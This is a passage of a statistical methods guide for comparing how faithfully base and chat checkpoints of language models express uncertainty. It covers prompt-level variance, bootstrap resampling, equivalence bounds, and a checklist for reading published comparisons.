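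The tracking score has the opposite problem, because sparse confidence bins count as much as full ones. If a chat checkpoint has 40, 120 and 810 answers in three bins, with the same spread of scores in each, the equally weighted average of the bin means is only as precise as an ordinary average of about 260 answers. The formula for n is therefore only a starting point. Before the main run, the group should calculate the tracking score on resampled pilot data and add questions if the standard error is too large.

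### Why more questions cannot replace more prompts

A prompt can affect one checkpoint's faithfulness more than the other's, so adding questions cannot make up for using too few prompts to estimate the difference. The same is true of hedging rates.

Suppose that the true difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.04, also an invented value. With 784 questions and 8 prompts, the standard error is

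√(0.3²/784 + 0.04²/8) = √(0.000115 + 0.000200) = 0.0177

This standard error is 66% larger than the 0.0107 from the questions alone, and the 95% margin of error grows from 0.021 to 0.035. The calculation assumes that 0.3 is the standard deviation across questions after averaging each question's difference over all the prompts used with it.

| Questions | Prompts | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | Power to detect 0.03 |
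|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | Variation ignored | 0.0107 | 0.030 | 80% |
| 784 | 1 | 0.0414 | 0.116 | 11% |
| 784 | 8 | 0.0177 | 0.050 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.0145 | 0.040 | 55% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 0.0103 | 0.029 | 83% |

Under these assumptions, a study needs at least 14 prompts to reach 80% power, even with unlimited questions, so 8 prompts would be too few. This is why the design has 32.

Ignoring the variation between prompts also produces false positives, and adding questions makes them more common. Suppose the two checkpoints are equally faithful on average over all prompts. A researcher with 8 prompts who counts only the variation between questions would report a significant difference 24% of the time with 784 questions and 68% of the time with 10,000. Messing similarly found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew. In his safety and ideology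 applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Prompts don't always matter this much. Messing found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and that most of the variance came from the questions. The group should therefore replace the invented 0.04 with an estimate from the pilot. All 8 pilot prompts use the same 100 questions, so differences between their results don't come from using different questions.

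The analysis needs the prompt term if the claim is about what post-training does in general, but not if it is only about 8 particular prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 overview from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for questions, separating accuracy on a fixed set from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Psychologists have a similar problem when samples of people respond to samples of stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* warns that conventional power calculations fail in such experiments because they ignore variation between the stimuli.

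### Resampling questions and prompts

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. The tracking score is more complicated, so the bootstrap is the easiest way to estimate its uncertainty. The researcher draws new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. The middle 95% of these scores form the confidence interval.

The group should draw 32 whole prompts with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's questions and arms. A prompt drawn twice counts twice. The group then recalculates both checkpoints' tracking scores and takes the difference. It repeats the whole process, including the draw, perhaps 2,000 times. The spread of the differences already includes the variation between questions, because each prompt in the design above has its own 50 questions.

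*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also resamples the items within each chosen sentence template. With the invented values above, this would count the variation between questions twice and raise the standard error from 0.0103 to about 0.0127. The paper also warns against relying on such intervals alone with only three or four templates.

Many studies instead run every question with every prompt. The results form a table with questions as rows and prompts as columns, and the researcher should resample the rows and columns separately. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) showed that this method usually gives slightly wide intervals, while resampling individual cells can be badly misleading. With 784 questions and 8 prompts, resampling the 6,272 cells individually would understate the prompts' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 784.

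The second run of the base checkpoint tests the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a clear difference between the two base runs, the group should look for a fault before comparing the base checkpoint with any other.

The same study fixes equivalence bounds in advance. A researcher needs them to claim that nothing changed, because a confidence interval that includes zero may also include large differences. The group could call the tracking score unchanged only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.03 and +0.03. With a standard error of 0.0103, the measured difference would have to be within about 0.013 of zero, which will happen about 79% of the time if the true difference is zero.

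### What different results would support

In this table, "tracking" means how well hedges follow the checkpoint's own internal confidence, as measured by the tracking score.

| Result in the chat checkpoint | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hedges, with tracking and internal confidence unchanged | Post-training made the wording blunter, but the remaining hedges are as well placed as before | Whether the interval for tracking lies within the equivalence bounds |
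| Fewer hedges because internal confidence rose, with the same wording at each level of confidence | Sharpening explains the change, and the checkpoint is no less ready to express doubt | Whether accuracy rose as much as confidence |
| Weaker tracking at the same levels of confidence | Post-training weakened the link between confidence and wording | Whether both estimates of confidence agree |
| More hedges and a higher cMFG, with no gain over the shuffled baseline | The checkpoint hedges more, but not in better places | Whether it hedges nearly every answer |
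| A difference that vanishes when the demonstrations match | The demonstrations caused the original difference | Whether the difference returns at other hedged shares |
| A difference that vanishes when both checkpoints use plain text | The difference depends on the template | The base checkpoint in the template |
| A difference found with only one estimate of internal confidence | A change in that measurement, but no firm conclusion about faithfulness | Answer length, temperature and the treatment of non-answers |
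| A difference in hedging that vanishes on questions where both checkpoints give the same answer | The change comes mainly from the questions with new answers | Accuracy on those questions |
| An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the equivalence bounds | No conclusion either way | Whether more prompts or more questions would narrow it most |

Real results may fall between these patterns. *The Alignment Paradox* counted confident wrong answers in three arms: the base checkpoint with demonstrations in plain text, the chat checkpoint with the same plain prompt, and the chat checkpoint with its template. The last column, calculated from the counts, is the share of the total increase that comes with the template.

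| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template | Template's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 66% |

The study concludes that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Measured by number of answers, that is true only for Mistral, and only narrowly. Ratios give the conclusion more support, since the weights multiply the Qwen3 count by 4.1 and the template multiplies it by another 2.4, but for Llama the two factors are almost equal. The results support the narrower claim that the chat checkpoint makes confident errors more often than the base checkpoint, even with the base checkpoint's prompt.

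The size of the effect is less certain. In the study's main comparison, Qwen3 8B's counts are 50 for the base checkpoint and 1,768 for the chat checkpoint, a ratio of 35 instead of 10. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because both comparisons cover 22,267 questions and the study's standard method always picks the most likely token.

### A checklist for reading a published comparison

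1. The checkpoints come from different pretrained models. The model cards name different base models, or the paper matches models only by name and size.

2. The demonstrations set the hedging rate. The printed prompts show examples for the base checkpoint only, or all the example answers are plain. If the paper doesn't print its prompts, readers cannot rule this out.

3. The template changed along with the weights. The list of conditions has no arm with the chat checkpoint in plain text, or the wording of the instruction differs between formats.

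4. The checkpoints answered different shares of the questions. The paper gives no answer rate for each arm, or the rates are far apart. In one of Cacioli's tests, his program could read an answer in 470 of 498 responses from the trained model but only 66 of 498 from the control. He warned that this prevented a fully controlled comparison.

5. The judge scores one checkpoint's style more accurately. The human check covers only chat answers, or the paper gives one agreement figure for all arms. Even a high figure, such as the correlation of 0.884 for short answers in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, does not show that a judge would do as well on base output.

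6. More hedging looks like better faithfulness. cMFG rises while average decisiveness falls, and the paper reports neither a shuffled baseline nor a correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

7. The estimate of internal confidence favours one checkpoint. The paper uses a single estimate, the sampling temperatures differ, or it compares whole-answer probabilities for answers of very different lengths.

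8. A change in accuracy affects the calibration score. The paper gives ECE without the accuracy and average confidence of each checkpoint.

9. The error bars omit the prompts. The methods section describes resampling questions but only one prompt per arm, as in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) is more open about this limit and states that its intervals do not cover other kinds of prompt for eliciting confidence.

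10. The sample is smaller than the name of the benchmark suggests. If the number of questions is hard to find, the percentages may reveal it. In the three-arm comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 15 of the 18 accuracies on MMLU match whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most of the arms used 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. An accuracy of 70% would then have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

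11. The researchers chose the comparison after seeing the results. A table reports the best prompt for each model or dataset without testing it on new questions, or the main outcome differs from the one in the published plan.
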